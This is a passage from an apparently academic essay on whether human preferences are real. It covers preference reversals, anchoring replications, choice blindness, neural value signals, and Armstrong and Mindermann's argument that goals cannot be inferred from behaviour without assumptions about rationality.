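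A realist could take this annoyance ranking as the real evaluation and the price as an inaccurate expression of it. Ariely and colleagues answer that a dollar is a familiar unit, since people know what other small pleasures it buys. They found the same pattern without money. They asked half the participants whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or listen to the noise for one minute, and asked the other half the same question with three minutes of noise. The first group then accepted up to 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second up to 162 seconds.

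### Does practice uncover a preference or create one?

Plott interpreted such findings differently, proposing in his discovered preference hypothesis that people do have coherent preferences but need practice, feedback and real consequences to find out what they are. If he is right, the first answers of a student who has never sold a lottery ticket are weak evidence of what she prefers, and reversals should become rarer as people gain experience.

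In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared decisions inside and outside markets, and studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback. According to Collins and James, these experiments made reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as random mistakes would. This is good evidence that a single round of hypothetical questions makes people look more inconsistent than they are.

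The result of Cox and Grether's auctions is weaker evidence that the bidders had preferences to discover. As Ariely and colleagues note, the bidders adjusted their bids in response to the market price. A bidder who learns the going rate for a bet can make her price agree with her choice without learning anything about her own tastes. To test whether bidders are discovering their preferences or copying the market price, we could start several markets at different arbitrary prices and see whether the prices converge.

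In a test of this kind, Ariely and colleagues divided 53 students into groups of six to eight and had them bid the payment they would accept to hear the unpleasant noise. In each round, the three lowest bidders listened to the noise and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Before bidding, some groups considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. For the 60-second noise, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups, and this gap did not appear to narrow over nine rounds. Within seven of the eight groups, though, bids converged on a price that the group had set more or less by accident.

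Plott could fairly say that nine rounds in 25 minutes are too few, especially for a product that nobody trades. People who buy bread every week may know much better what it is worth to them. But unless he says roughly how much practice is enough, no failure to converge can count against his hypothesis.

### How solid is the anchoring result?

Later attempts to reproduce the effect of arbitrary numbers on prices have had mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the research with noises and described their result as a failed replication.

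Maniadis and colleagues also give a general reason to be cautious about surprising first findings. Suppose that 10 of every 100 surprising hypotheses are true, and that experiments confirm 80 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. We should then expect 8 correct confirmations and 4.5 mistaken ones, so only 64 per cent of the confirmed hypotheses are true. If the experiments are small and confirm only 20 per cent of the true hypotheses, the figure falls to 31 per cent.

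This argument is strongest against an isolated result, but Ariely and colleagues reported six experiments, and psychologists had already found that arbitrary numbers influence what people say they would pay for lotteries and public goods. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, also dispute that the replication failed, because they consider the new results entirely consistent with the original ones. An imprecise estimate can be consistent with both no effect and a large one, in which case it is weak evidence for either side. Arbitrary numbers probably do affect what people will pay for some things, but it isn't safe to assume that a social security number will usually triple what a person pays for a keyboard.

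### Consistent choices from a budget

Economists can also measure how closely someone's choices fit a single ranking. The shopper in the earlier example spent £10 on six apples and two chocolate bars when two apples and three bars would have cost £8. On another day, apples still cost £1 but bars cost £5, and she spent £17 on two apples and three bars when six apples and two bars would have cost £16. Each day, she passed over the basket she bought on the other day, although she could afford it.

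The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such a conflict is. It is the fraction below which we must shrink all her budgets to make the conflict disappear. If we pretend she had slightly less than 16/17 of her money each day, she could not afford the basket of six apples and two bars on the second day, and her purchases no longer conflict. Her score is therefore 16/17, or about 0.94. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

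In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 problems in which they divided a budget between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to do so. The average consistency score was about 0.88. Most people therefore came fairly close to choosing as if they had one stable ranking, which would be surprising if their answers were random.

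A high score doesn't show that the ranking existed before the experiment. Someone who always spends half her money on each account scores a perfect 1, whether she thought hard about risk or picked the rule because it was easy. Ariely and colleagues similarly point out that a person who remembered all her choices and kept the later ones in line with them would never be inconsistent, even if the first had been arbitrary. They also cite Gary Becker's observation that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less, on average, of whatever became more expensive. We can only rule out random choice as the explanation of a high score by checking how random choosers would do on the same problems.

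The Dutch result is also compatible with Lichtenstein and Slovic's. Choi and his colleagues asked one kind of question 25 times, while the students whose preferences reversed had answered two kinds. A person can be consistent when dividing budgets and consistent when pricing lottery tickets, even if the two sets of answers imply different preferences.

### Defending the wrong photograph

We might hope to resolve such disagreements by asking people for their reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

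People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure rose to at most 26 per cent when Johansson and colleagues included everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. People were no more likely to notice the switch when the two faces looked less alike.

The people who did not notice the switch explained choices they had not made, and they sounded as confident and gave as much detail as when they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, for example praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn, so some explanations still reflected the real reasons. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom used abstract patterns as well as faces, and found that people often later remembered the switched picture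 as the one they had chosen.

These results make it harder to settle the argument about the office worker by asking her. If she says she took the chocolate because she'd had a hard day, she may be reporting what moved her, or she may be making up a plausible explanation afterwards. But the card trick doesn't show that people had no preference when they pointed at a face. They may have had a slight one and soon forgotten it, since nothing depended on the outcome.

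There is some evidence that such mistakes also affect what people later prefer. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) studied people who obtained the face they wanted by making the wrong movement. These people confidently rejected the face, and their later preferences changed as a result. A mistaken belief about what they had chosen seems to have helped create a preference.

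### Fruit next week, chocolate now

The office worker's fortnight comes from a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen with 200 employees in Amsterdam. The experimenters offered each employee a free snack and asked which one they would like in a week's time. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later the experimenters came back, pretended not to know what anyone had picked, and let everyone choose again.

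Of the 99 people who had picked fruit, about 70 now took something unhealthy. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen had reminded people that they could have any snack they wanted. The reminder may have encouraged some to change their minds, but it can't explain why nearly all the changes were away from fruit.

They explain the pattern with a model in which people give extra weight to immediate benefits. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of benefit on the day and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 on the day and 100 later. If a person counts anything in the future at half its value, then at the trolley

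fruit = 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125, and chocolate = 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

A week earlier, all the benefits are still in the future, so

fruit = 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5, and chocolate = 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

A person may plan to eat fruit in a week and then take chocolate when the time comes, although neither snack has changed. Such choices are regular enough for one short formula to predict them, and they are even consistent if "chocolate in a week" and "chocolate now" count as different options.

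This way of distinguishing options works less well for another of Read and van Leeuwen's findings. They approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Among those choosing a snack for late afternoon the following week, 78 per cent of the hungry people picked something unhealthy, compared with 56 per cent of those who had just eaten. Both groups were choosing from the same snacks for the same time of day. To treat these as different options, we would have to say that people care how hungry they were when they chose a week earlier, and few people would say they care about that.

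The experiment is also evidence against the colleague's view that the office worker misjudged what she would want. Some people chose in the late afternoon what they would eat at the same time the following week, so they could judge their future hunger by their present hunger. Few of them picked fruit, but 82 per cent of those who did changed their minds when the time came. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know how strong the craving is, but they ask their future selves to show a restraint that they won't show now.

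### Which rankings hold steady?

Someone with a complete preference ordering that doesn't depend on context would give the same answer on the form and at the trolley, before and after lunch, and whether asked to choose or to name a price. These experiments are strong evidence that many people have no such ordering, even if the size of some effects is uncertain. But an ordering can have gaps and still be definite elsewhere. The student whose range for a bottle of wine runs from $5 to $30 would clearly rather have the wine than $2, and rather have $60 than the wine. For amounts within her range, she may have no existing preference for a question to uncover.

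The experiments also don't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers looked for them where they expected to find them. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with nearly equal average payouts. In the pair that produced the most reversals, 40 of 66 people reversed, but presumably hardly anyone would have reversed if the safe bet had paid $400. Even in experiments where people set arbitrary prices, they consistently wanted more money to put up with a longer noise. None of this suggests that asking a question in a different form or changing the starting number could make an ordinary person prefer agony to comfort.

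People may be less sure whether milder experiences are pleasant. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, is named after the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends that painting a fence is a treat. The economists argue that people sometimes can't tell whether even a familiar activity is pleasant. If so, they may lack a settled preference about whether to do some things at all, as well as about how much to pay for them.

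Constructed preferences can still be real. A person who decides only when she reaches the trolley has still decided, just as a sentence that someone composes while speaking is a real sentence. A realist can hold that the office worker had no ranking of next week's snacks until she saw the form, that she then formed one, and that she formed a different one when the chocolate was in front of her. The anti-realist argument requires that equally good models attribute different preferences to her even at a single moment, and none of these experiments tested that.

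## Whether the brain computes a value for each option

Two models that attribute different preferences to the office worker at the trolley may predict her behaviour equally well, but perhaps only one matches what happens in her brain. Suppose some of her brain cells fire faster the more a snack is worth to her, and she takes whichever snack makes them fire fastest. A model in which nothing in her favoured that snack would then be wrong about something physical, the firing rate of those cells. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, think they have found cells like this.

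Economists seldom claim that the brain computes a value for each option. Milton Friedman compared people to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry, though he needn't have. Hayden and Niv (2021) write in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that neuroeconomists have generally assumed that the brain really contains the values that economists treat as a convenient description. They define a value as a single number for an item's worth, on a common scale for things such as food, water and free time.

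### One drop of this for four of that

The classic evidence comes from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*. They recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey might prefer juice A to juice B drop for drop, but give up a drop of A for enough of B. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of choices that went to B as the amount of B rose. In one case the curve reached 50% at 4.1 drops, so one drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B to that monkey.

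Suppose this monkey takes two drops of A over six drops of B. The offers are worth 8.2 and 6, measured in drops of B. Some cells tracked the value of one of the offers, such as the 6. Others tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose, here 8.2, and others responded to the taste of the chosen juice regardless of the amount. The value signals didn't depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey moved to choose. But Hayden and Niv say that most cells in the region show no relation to value, and that among the rest, some fire faster as value rises and others fire more slowly.

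A cell that seems to track the value of six drops of B might only be responding to the number of drops. This is a less plausible explanation for chosen-value cells, which have to respond about equally to one drop of A and four drops of B. But these cells represent the value of an offer the monkey has already picked, so they are poor candidates for the cause of the choice. There is older evidence that cells in the region respond to more than quantity. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes cells that respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

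Brain scans suggest that people have a similar signal. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) question whether there is a common scale, but they accept that overlapping brain regions respond to the worth of money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. Activity in one part of these regions tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, in *The root of all value* (2012), called such a shared signal a neural common currency.

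Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A program trained to estimate a lottery's value from brain activity when people saw the lottery could also do so when they heard it. The brain activity it used therefore isn't just a response to how the options look, but it could still reflect excitement or attention, which also tend to rise with value.

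### Does changing the activity change the choice?

If these cells cause choices, interfering with them should alter what animals choose. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), Ballesta and colleagues applied a weak electric current to the region in monkeys. They report that the current disrupted the comparison of values but left the values of the offers unchanged. Disrupting the comparison could make the monkey's choices near its exchange rate of 4.1 more erratic without moving the rate, whereas changing the values could move it to 3 or 6.

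In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off a related brain area. The mice's exchange rates between juices shifted erratically and their choices became more variable. People with damage to a nearby region can also be indecisive and make poor economic choices, according to *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023).

In rats, however, inactivating the medial orbitofrontal cortex didn't affect economic choices (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018). This doesn't directly contradict the result from Kuwabara and colleagues, who switched off a different area in mice. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue more generally that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose between things whose value they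 have directly experienced. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a situation, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including how good they will be. The stimulation results show that the region can influence choices, but it would also do so if it supplied these predictions.

### What else the cells might be tracking

Hayden and Niv offer a simpler explanation for some of the recordings. Suppose an experiment uses three options, and a cell responds to each at a different rate that has nothing to do with value. Of the six possible orders of the three rates, one matches the order of the options' values and another reverses it, so a third of such cells would seem to track value by chance. This objection is weaker when researchers vary the amounts on offer, because six levels of value allow 720 possible orders, and in only two do the rates rise or fall steadily with value.

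Their objection about context is more serious. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found cells that responded strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse but weakly when it was better. Hayden and Niv think this looks like the result of comparing the two rewards, whereas a stored value should be an input to that comparison. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that the responses of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex to a juice stayed the same when the other juice on offer changed.

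But the cells adjust to the range of values on offer. A cell that fires up to 20 times a second might add four spikes a second for each drop when offers run from nothing to five drops, but only two when they run up to ten. Five drops would then produce 10 spikes a second instead of 20. If the rest of the brain didn't correct for this, choices would become biased. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), changing the range doesn't alter the animals' preferences, so the brain must make that correction somewhere. The cells may therefore represent values on a scale that changes with the range of offers.

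### Choosing without values

A brain could also learn what to do without storing the value of each action. In the actor-critic model, which Hayden and Niv describe, a critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation overall, and an actor holds a tendency to perform each action. When an action yields more reward than the critic estimated, the tendency to repeat it grows. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always earns the maximum, but nobody could tell from its tendencies that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

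Some experiments suggest that people learn in a similar way. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options paid out more often, and separately which of two others led to losses less often. Suppose the worse option in the first pair wins £1 a quarter of the time, and the better option in the second pair loses £1 a quarter of the time, so they are worth 25p and −25p on average. When people later chose between two such options, they tended to pick the one that could only lose them money. That makes sense if they had learned to choose the better option in each pair and avoid the worse one. But it also makes sense if they had learned each option's value relative to the other in its pair, and Palminteri's title, which refers to "contextual modulation of value signals", suggests that explanation.

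People may instead only compare options with each other. Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, liken this to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two objects without showing what either weighs. They distinguish such models from ones in which people work out each option's value separately, and from ones in which people compare options using a value scale.

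In a model called decision by sampling, people judge a sum of money only by comparing it with other sums they remember. Suppose someone remembers receiving £10, £20, £40, £70, £120, £150, £180, £300, £600 and £950. A prize of £100 is larger than four of these, £200 is larger than seven, £900 is larger than nine, and £1,000 is larger than all ten. Raising the prize from £100 to £200 therefore improves its rank by three places, while raising it from £900 to £1,000 improves it by only one. This person will behave as if money mattered less to them the more they had, although they have only counted how often one number exceeds another.

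The priority heuristic is another way to choose between gambles without calculating their overall value. Someone using it looks first at the smallest prize in each. If she is choosing between £45 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, the smallest prizes are £45 and £0, so she takes the £45. If they had been close, she would have compared the chances of getting them and, if those were close too, the largest prizes.

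Vlaev and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged what a 50 per cent chance of £200 was worth. The most popular answer was £60 when the options ran from £40 to £70, and £100 when they ran from £90 to £120. Someone who valued the gamble at £60 should have picked £90 from the second list. This is good evidence against a fixed value that people look up, but not against a value they work out while looking at the options.

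Preferences could be real even if the brain only compares options. A pan balance can rank any two objects by weight, and the ranking is a fact about how the balance would tip. Vlaev and colleagues point out that researchers can construct a scale of loudness from people's judgements about pairs of sounds, and use it to predict which sound they will call louder. An observer might similarly construct a utility scale for someone whose brain contains none. These utilities would be a useful fiction that summarises real comparisons. Those comparisons may not form a consistent ranking, as with the buyer who compared three cars feature by feature.

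### Two tests

Hayden and Niv propose experiments that could test whether cells encode value or something else. One uses the fact that values should add up. If a monkey sees a new combination of two symbols, each of which promises 0.1 millilitres of juice, cells that encode value should respond much as they do to a single symbol for 0.2 millilitres. Cells that encode the identity of each symbol need not. Hayden and Niv knew of no such experiment when they wrote. A cell that tracked only the total volume would also pass this test, so a better version would combine different juices. For the monkey with the exchange rate of 4.1, one drop of A together with 4.1 drops of B should produce the same response as two drops of A, provided the monkey doesn't mind the juices being mixed.

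The other test separates value from preference. Researchers can train people to choose a snack more often just by directing their attention to it, though the snack is no better than before. If a cell encodes the snack's value, its activity shouldn't change, but Hayden and Niv report that orbitofrontal activity does change after this training. Those who think the brain computes value can answer that the training made the snack more valuable to these people. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that this is hard to settle, because researchers infer value from preference and have no independent measure to check it against.

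This result is less damaging to a realist about preferences than to a neuroeconomist. If the cells respond to what people prefer and not to what the snack is worth, they could still be the physical basis of a preference.

### A reply from 2026

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends a broader version of the value theory. He argues that even the actor-critic model depends on a common scale, because it has to add up rewards of different kinds, such as food and safety, to determine which tendencies to strengthen. The scale is needed for learning, but the brain needn't consult it when choosing.

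Hayden and Niv had already accepted that such models presuppose a common scale of reward in this sense, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as using a value. If past rewards trained the office worker to reach for chocolate, a common scale may help explain how she acquired the habit, but it doesn't follow that anything in her brain at four o'clock represents chocolate as better than fruit.

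Sripada also says that people use value to choose between shortcuts, weighing how accurate each has been against the time and effort it takes. He concedes that someone who then uses a shortcut doesn't choose among the options directly by their value.

Sripada illustrates his account of context effects with a hiring example. Candidate A has the better personality and candidate B the better work ethic, and employers choose each half the time. Then a third candidate, much like A, applies. In the model he favours, the employer's attention moves between the two qualities while evidence for each candidate builds up. B benefits whenever the employer thinks about work ethic, but A and the newcomer split the benefit when she thinks about personality. Employers then choose A roughly 25 per cent of the time, the newcomer roughly 25 per cent and B roughly 50 per cent.

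So a brain can use a scale of value and still make choices that depend on context. But on this defence, values lack the stability that made them attractive to realists. The employer works out how much she values A during the choice, rather than looking it up, and the result depends on who else has applied and where her attention goes. Sripada says that the evidence for several parts of his theory is not decisive.

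### What a positive finding would prove

Suppose that later experiments confirm the value theory, and that scientists can read the signal in the office worker's brain. It is stronger for fruit on the first Monday and stronger for chocolate at the trolley. This would be good evidence that each of her rankings was real when she made it. But her colleagues could keep arguing. The one who calls her weak-willed thinks that something in her favoured the chocolate at four o'clock and overpowered what she wanted on reflection, so he would expect the signal for chocolate to be stronger then.

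Padoa-Schioppa and Assad calculated the monkey's values from its choices and then looked for cells that matched them. Cells that tracked what the monkey would have wanted on reflection would not have counted as value cells if that differed from what it chose. To find reflective preferences in the brain, scientists would first need some other evidence of what those preferences are.

We might learn more about how strong a preference is from recordings of brain cells. If fruit raises the firing rate of a cell in someone's brain 60 per cent as much as chocolate does, this suggests that she wants fruit 60 per cent as much as chocolate. But the next stage of the circuit might respond to the cube of that increase, which would make the signal for fruit much weaker relative to chocolate's by the time it affects her choice. Scientists would therefore have to learn how the rest of the brain uses the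 signal, and would still have to decide which stage measures how much she wants the fruit.

There may also be more than one value signal. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in several other parts of the brain, and interfering with those parts also affects decisions. In Sripada's example of how two systems might disagree, one plans ahead and values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while the other has learned from experience to do B. He suggests that the brain settles such conflicts by estimating which system is better to follow. Finding out which system the brain followed would explain why the office worker took the chocolate, but it would not show that the other system's ranking was any less hers.

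## Separating a person's goals from their mistakes

The colleague who calls the office worker weak-willed divides her behaviour into something she wants and something that gets in the way. Brain recordings may not show him how to separate the two, and evidence about her behaviour isn't enough on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation can't tell what the person wants without assuming something about how rational they are.

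### A planner and a reward function

A person's policy, π, specifies what she does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy with two components. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how good that action is for her. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her good sense, biases and lapses. If p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is one possible explanation of her behavior.

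The office worker's case needs only two situations, the form and the trolley, and two actions, choosing fruit and choosing chocolate. Her policy is to choose fruit on the form and chocolate at the trolley.

Theorem 1 has two halves, each with a one-line proof:

- For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Proof: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
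- For any planner p and any policy π that p can return, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π. Proof: if p can return π, it does so for some reward function, and that one will do.

So the office worker might want fruit both times, chocolate both times, or the opposite of whatever she took, and for each possibility some planner would explain what she did. Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling all her rewards doesn't change which action is best. If she never made mistakes, an observer could also narrow down her rewards by watching her in enough different environments. But here the observer already knows what she would do in every environment, so watching her more wouldn't help.

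Her regret measures how badly she does by her own standards. It is V* − V, where V* is the highest total reward any policy could collect under R, and V is the total her policy collects.

The same measure applies to a machine that chooses snacks for her without knowing R. According to a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, however the machine chooses, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. If the machine makes two choices, with rewards from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 4. Tossing a coin each time gives an average regret of 2, whether fruit is worth 1 and chocolate −1 or the other way round, and no other way of choosing guarantees less.

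### Five accounts of the same fortnight

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three accounts, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy. In the first, an indifferent planner follows the policy regardless of the rewards, which are all zero. In the second, a greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the person gets a reward of 1 for doing what she does anyway. The third reverses both signs, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and she gets −1 for doing what she does.

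A more plausible account is that fruit is better for her but temptation distorts her choice at the trolley. Suppose fruit is always worth 1 to her and chocolate 0. Her planner selects the option with the higher value, but at the trolley it first adds 1.5 to the value of chocolate, so chocolate scores 1.5 against fruit's 1 and she chooses it. This account also has a counterpart, with both signs reversed, that predicts the same choices.

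| Account | Planner | Rewards | V* | V | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the highest reward | 1 for what she does, 0 otherwise | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Double negative | Takes the lowest reward | −1 for what she does, 0 otherwise | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Temptation | Takes the higher reward after adding 1.5 to chocolate at the trolley | Fruit 1, chocolate 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
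| Flipped temptation | Reverses the sign of every reward, then does the same | Fruit −1, chocolate 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann give the double negative a regret of −1 at each step. By their own definition it should be +1, because no policy can collect more than V*.

All five accounts predict the same behaviour, but they have different implications for how to help her. On the temptation account, the canteen would help her by taking chocolate off the trolley. On the flipped account, her only mistake was ticking fruit, so the canteen should bring chocolate both times. On the greedy account, the canteen should leave her alone, and on the indifferent account, nothing the canteen does matters to her.

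The colleague who thinks she prefers chocolate and was posing on the form has a slightly different account from the flipped one. In his account, chocolate is worth 1, fruit is worth 0, and the planner adds 1.5 to fruit on forms. This also fits her policy, with a regret of 1. It is the temptation account with the snacks and situations swapped, so neither colleague can easily claim his story is simpler.

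### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

We could still hope to dismiss the degenerate accounts as contrived by using a simplicity prior, which gives more complex explanations a lower initial probability. The usual prior measures an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and halves the initial probability for each extra bit. An explanation that needs 10 bits more than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable. In many similar problems, such a prior is enough to rule out absurd answers.

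Preferring simpler accounts works less well here. For any pair that fits her behaviour, however sensible, applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, and another short addition turns that into a program for the indifferent planner with zero rewards. Similar additions produce the greedy account and the double negative. If the additions total 50 bits and the shortest account of her takes a million bits, each degenerate account takes at most 1,000,050. This is the content of Proposition 7. By Proposition 8, reversing both signs also adds little, so the temptation account and its reversed version are similar in length.

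Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the temptation account and every other account needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if these conversions never add more than some small number of bits. Ordinary languages probably qualify, since a program can find the highest reward with a simple loop. But no definition of a reasonable language is generally accepted, and "small" is a matter of judgement.

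Penalising slow programs doesn't help much either. The greedy account would be slow if its planner ran her whole policy again to check each possible action, but a planner that can read the reward function's program can detect this repetition and run the policy once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate accounts, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

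### What Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove

These results show that the degenerate accounts are nearly as short as the shortest account, but they don't show that the sensible account is longer than they are. If the sensible account were the shortest by 50 bits, the prior would make it about a quadrillion times more probable than a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible account to be much longer than the shortest one. This is their Conjecture 9, which they argue for but don't prove.

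Their first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for wine and chocolates. A full account of one person would have to specify how strongly such numbers affect her for each product, along with thousands of other biases. We can calculate her regret in every situation from a sensible pair, and it will vary in complicated ways. The degenerate accounts give the same regret at every step.

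They also argue that her policy doesn't determine which sensible account is right, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one sensible account therefore requires information about whoever is judging her. This need not add much length, because specifying one of a thousand equally sensible accounts takes only about 10 bits.

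Finally, people have tried for thousands of years to infer goals from behaviour without finding a simple and explicit method. This is some evidence that one doesn't exist, but a short program can be very hard to find.

### Kokotajlo's comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that the same arguments would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E, where E is everything that happens. This explanation has degenerate rivals too: the initial conditions could be empty and the only law that E happens, or the initial conditions could be E itself and the laws do nothing. The true laws and conditions are also complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them after centuries of work. If Armstrong and Mindermann were right, he argued, simplicity could not lead physicists to the true laws,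 and few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on these grounds.

He also objected that a sensible account can be complicated and contain more information than the alternatives, yet still be the shortest. For example, a short program that prints the first million digits of pi also contains a method for calculating the next million, and this extra information doesn't make the program longer. Similarly, the shortest way to generate everything the office worker does might be to calculate what a person who wants fruit but gives in to temptation would do. The indifferent account would then contain the sensible one plus a useless addition.

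In the two-situation example this is clearly false, because "fruit on forms, chocolate from trolleys" is shorter than any explanation involving temptation. But goals become more useful for describing behavior as the number of situations grows. A list of a good chess player's moves in every possible position would be astronomically long, while a program that searches for checkmate can be short. People face a far wider variety of situations than a chess game presents, so the shortest program for a person might well mention goals.

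Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to predicting her policy. With unlimited data and computing power they could finish that work, but we would still have to decide how to divide her policy into goals and mistakes. He compared an account of her policy alone to a compressed file that unpacks into one picture, and an account that also fully records her biases to a file that unpacks into the same picture and a second, complicated one. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file has to be longer.

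Kokotajlo thought this assumed what was in dispute, because including the record of her biases adds almost no length if the record can be easily derived from the shortest program for her policy. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said nobody had found a simple way to get the record from the policy, and he counted that as evidence against the possibility.

Another participant was willing to accept that the problem extends to physics. We can predict events without separating laws from initial conditions, just as we can predict behaviour without separating goals from mistakes, but we need the separation to answer counterfactual questions. Kokotajlo gives the example of asking whether publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the only law is that E happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and publishing the codes seems harmless.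 The participant expected that if simplicity does lead to usable laws, it is because the universe really works by simple laws that stay the same when conditions change, but would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

Another difference is that physicists see the same laws operate on many different conditions, whereas nobody sees the same planner operate on many different reward functions. Psychologists could try to create such a case by paying people to win a game and recording their mistakes, but they would have to assume that the players want the money.

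Kokotajlo's criticism succeeds against the three arguments for Conjecture 9, so the conjecture remains open. He doesn't himself believe the sensible account is the shortest. He expects the simplest description of a person to have many components, and people to argue about which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. This concedes most of what Armstrong needs, because we might find all the components of the office worker's mind by looking for the simplest description and still not know which of them represent what she wants.

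Armstrong's point about reversed signs also still holds. A programmer can write "take the lowest" as briefly as "take the highest", and can list costs as briefly as rewards. Kokotajlo replied that any theory has a version with two reversals that cancel out, and that this doesn't make simplicity useless elsewhere. That is a good reply if we only use the theory as a whole, since the two versions make the same predictions. But someone who wants to help the office worker will use the reward function without the planner, and a reversed sign would then lead them to aim for what the worker least wants.

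Simplicity sometimes seems to help in practice. Kokotajlo describes someone who might want to help the poor, but who gives little, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. We can explain each of these facts separately, or we can suppose that he wants people to think he cares about the poor. Most of us would find the second explanation simpler and believe it. But both explanations treat him as fairly competent at getting what he wants, and we have already ruled out the ones that don't.

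### What could break the tie

The process that produces the behaviour can provide further evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confident manner. Her reward function in the second case is the negative of the one in the first.

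If we could read Alice's program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the estimate is above a half. Or we might find that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the estimate is below a half. We could infer what she wants from either finding only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and brain cells don't come with labels. To interpret the process, we need some prior idea of what makes a piece of it a belief or a goal.

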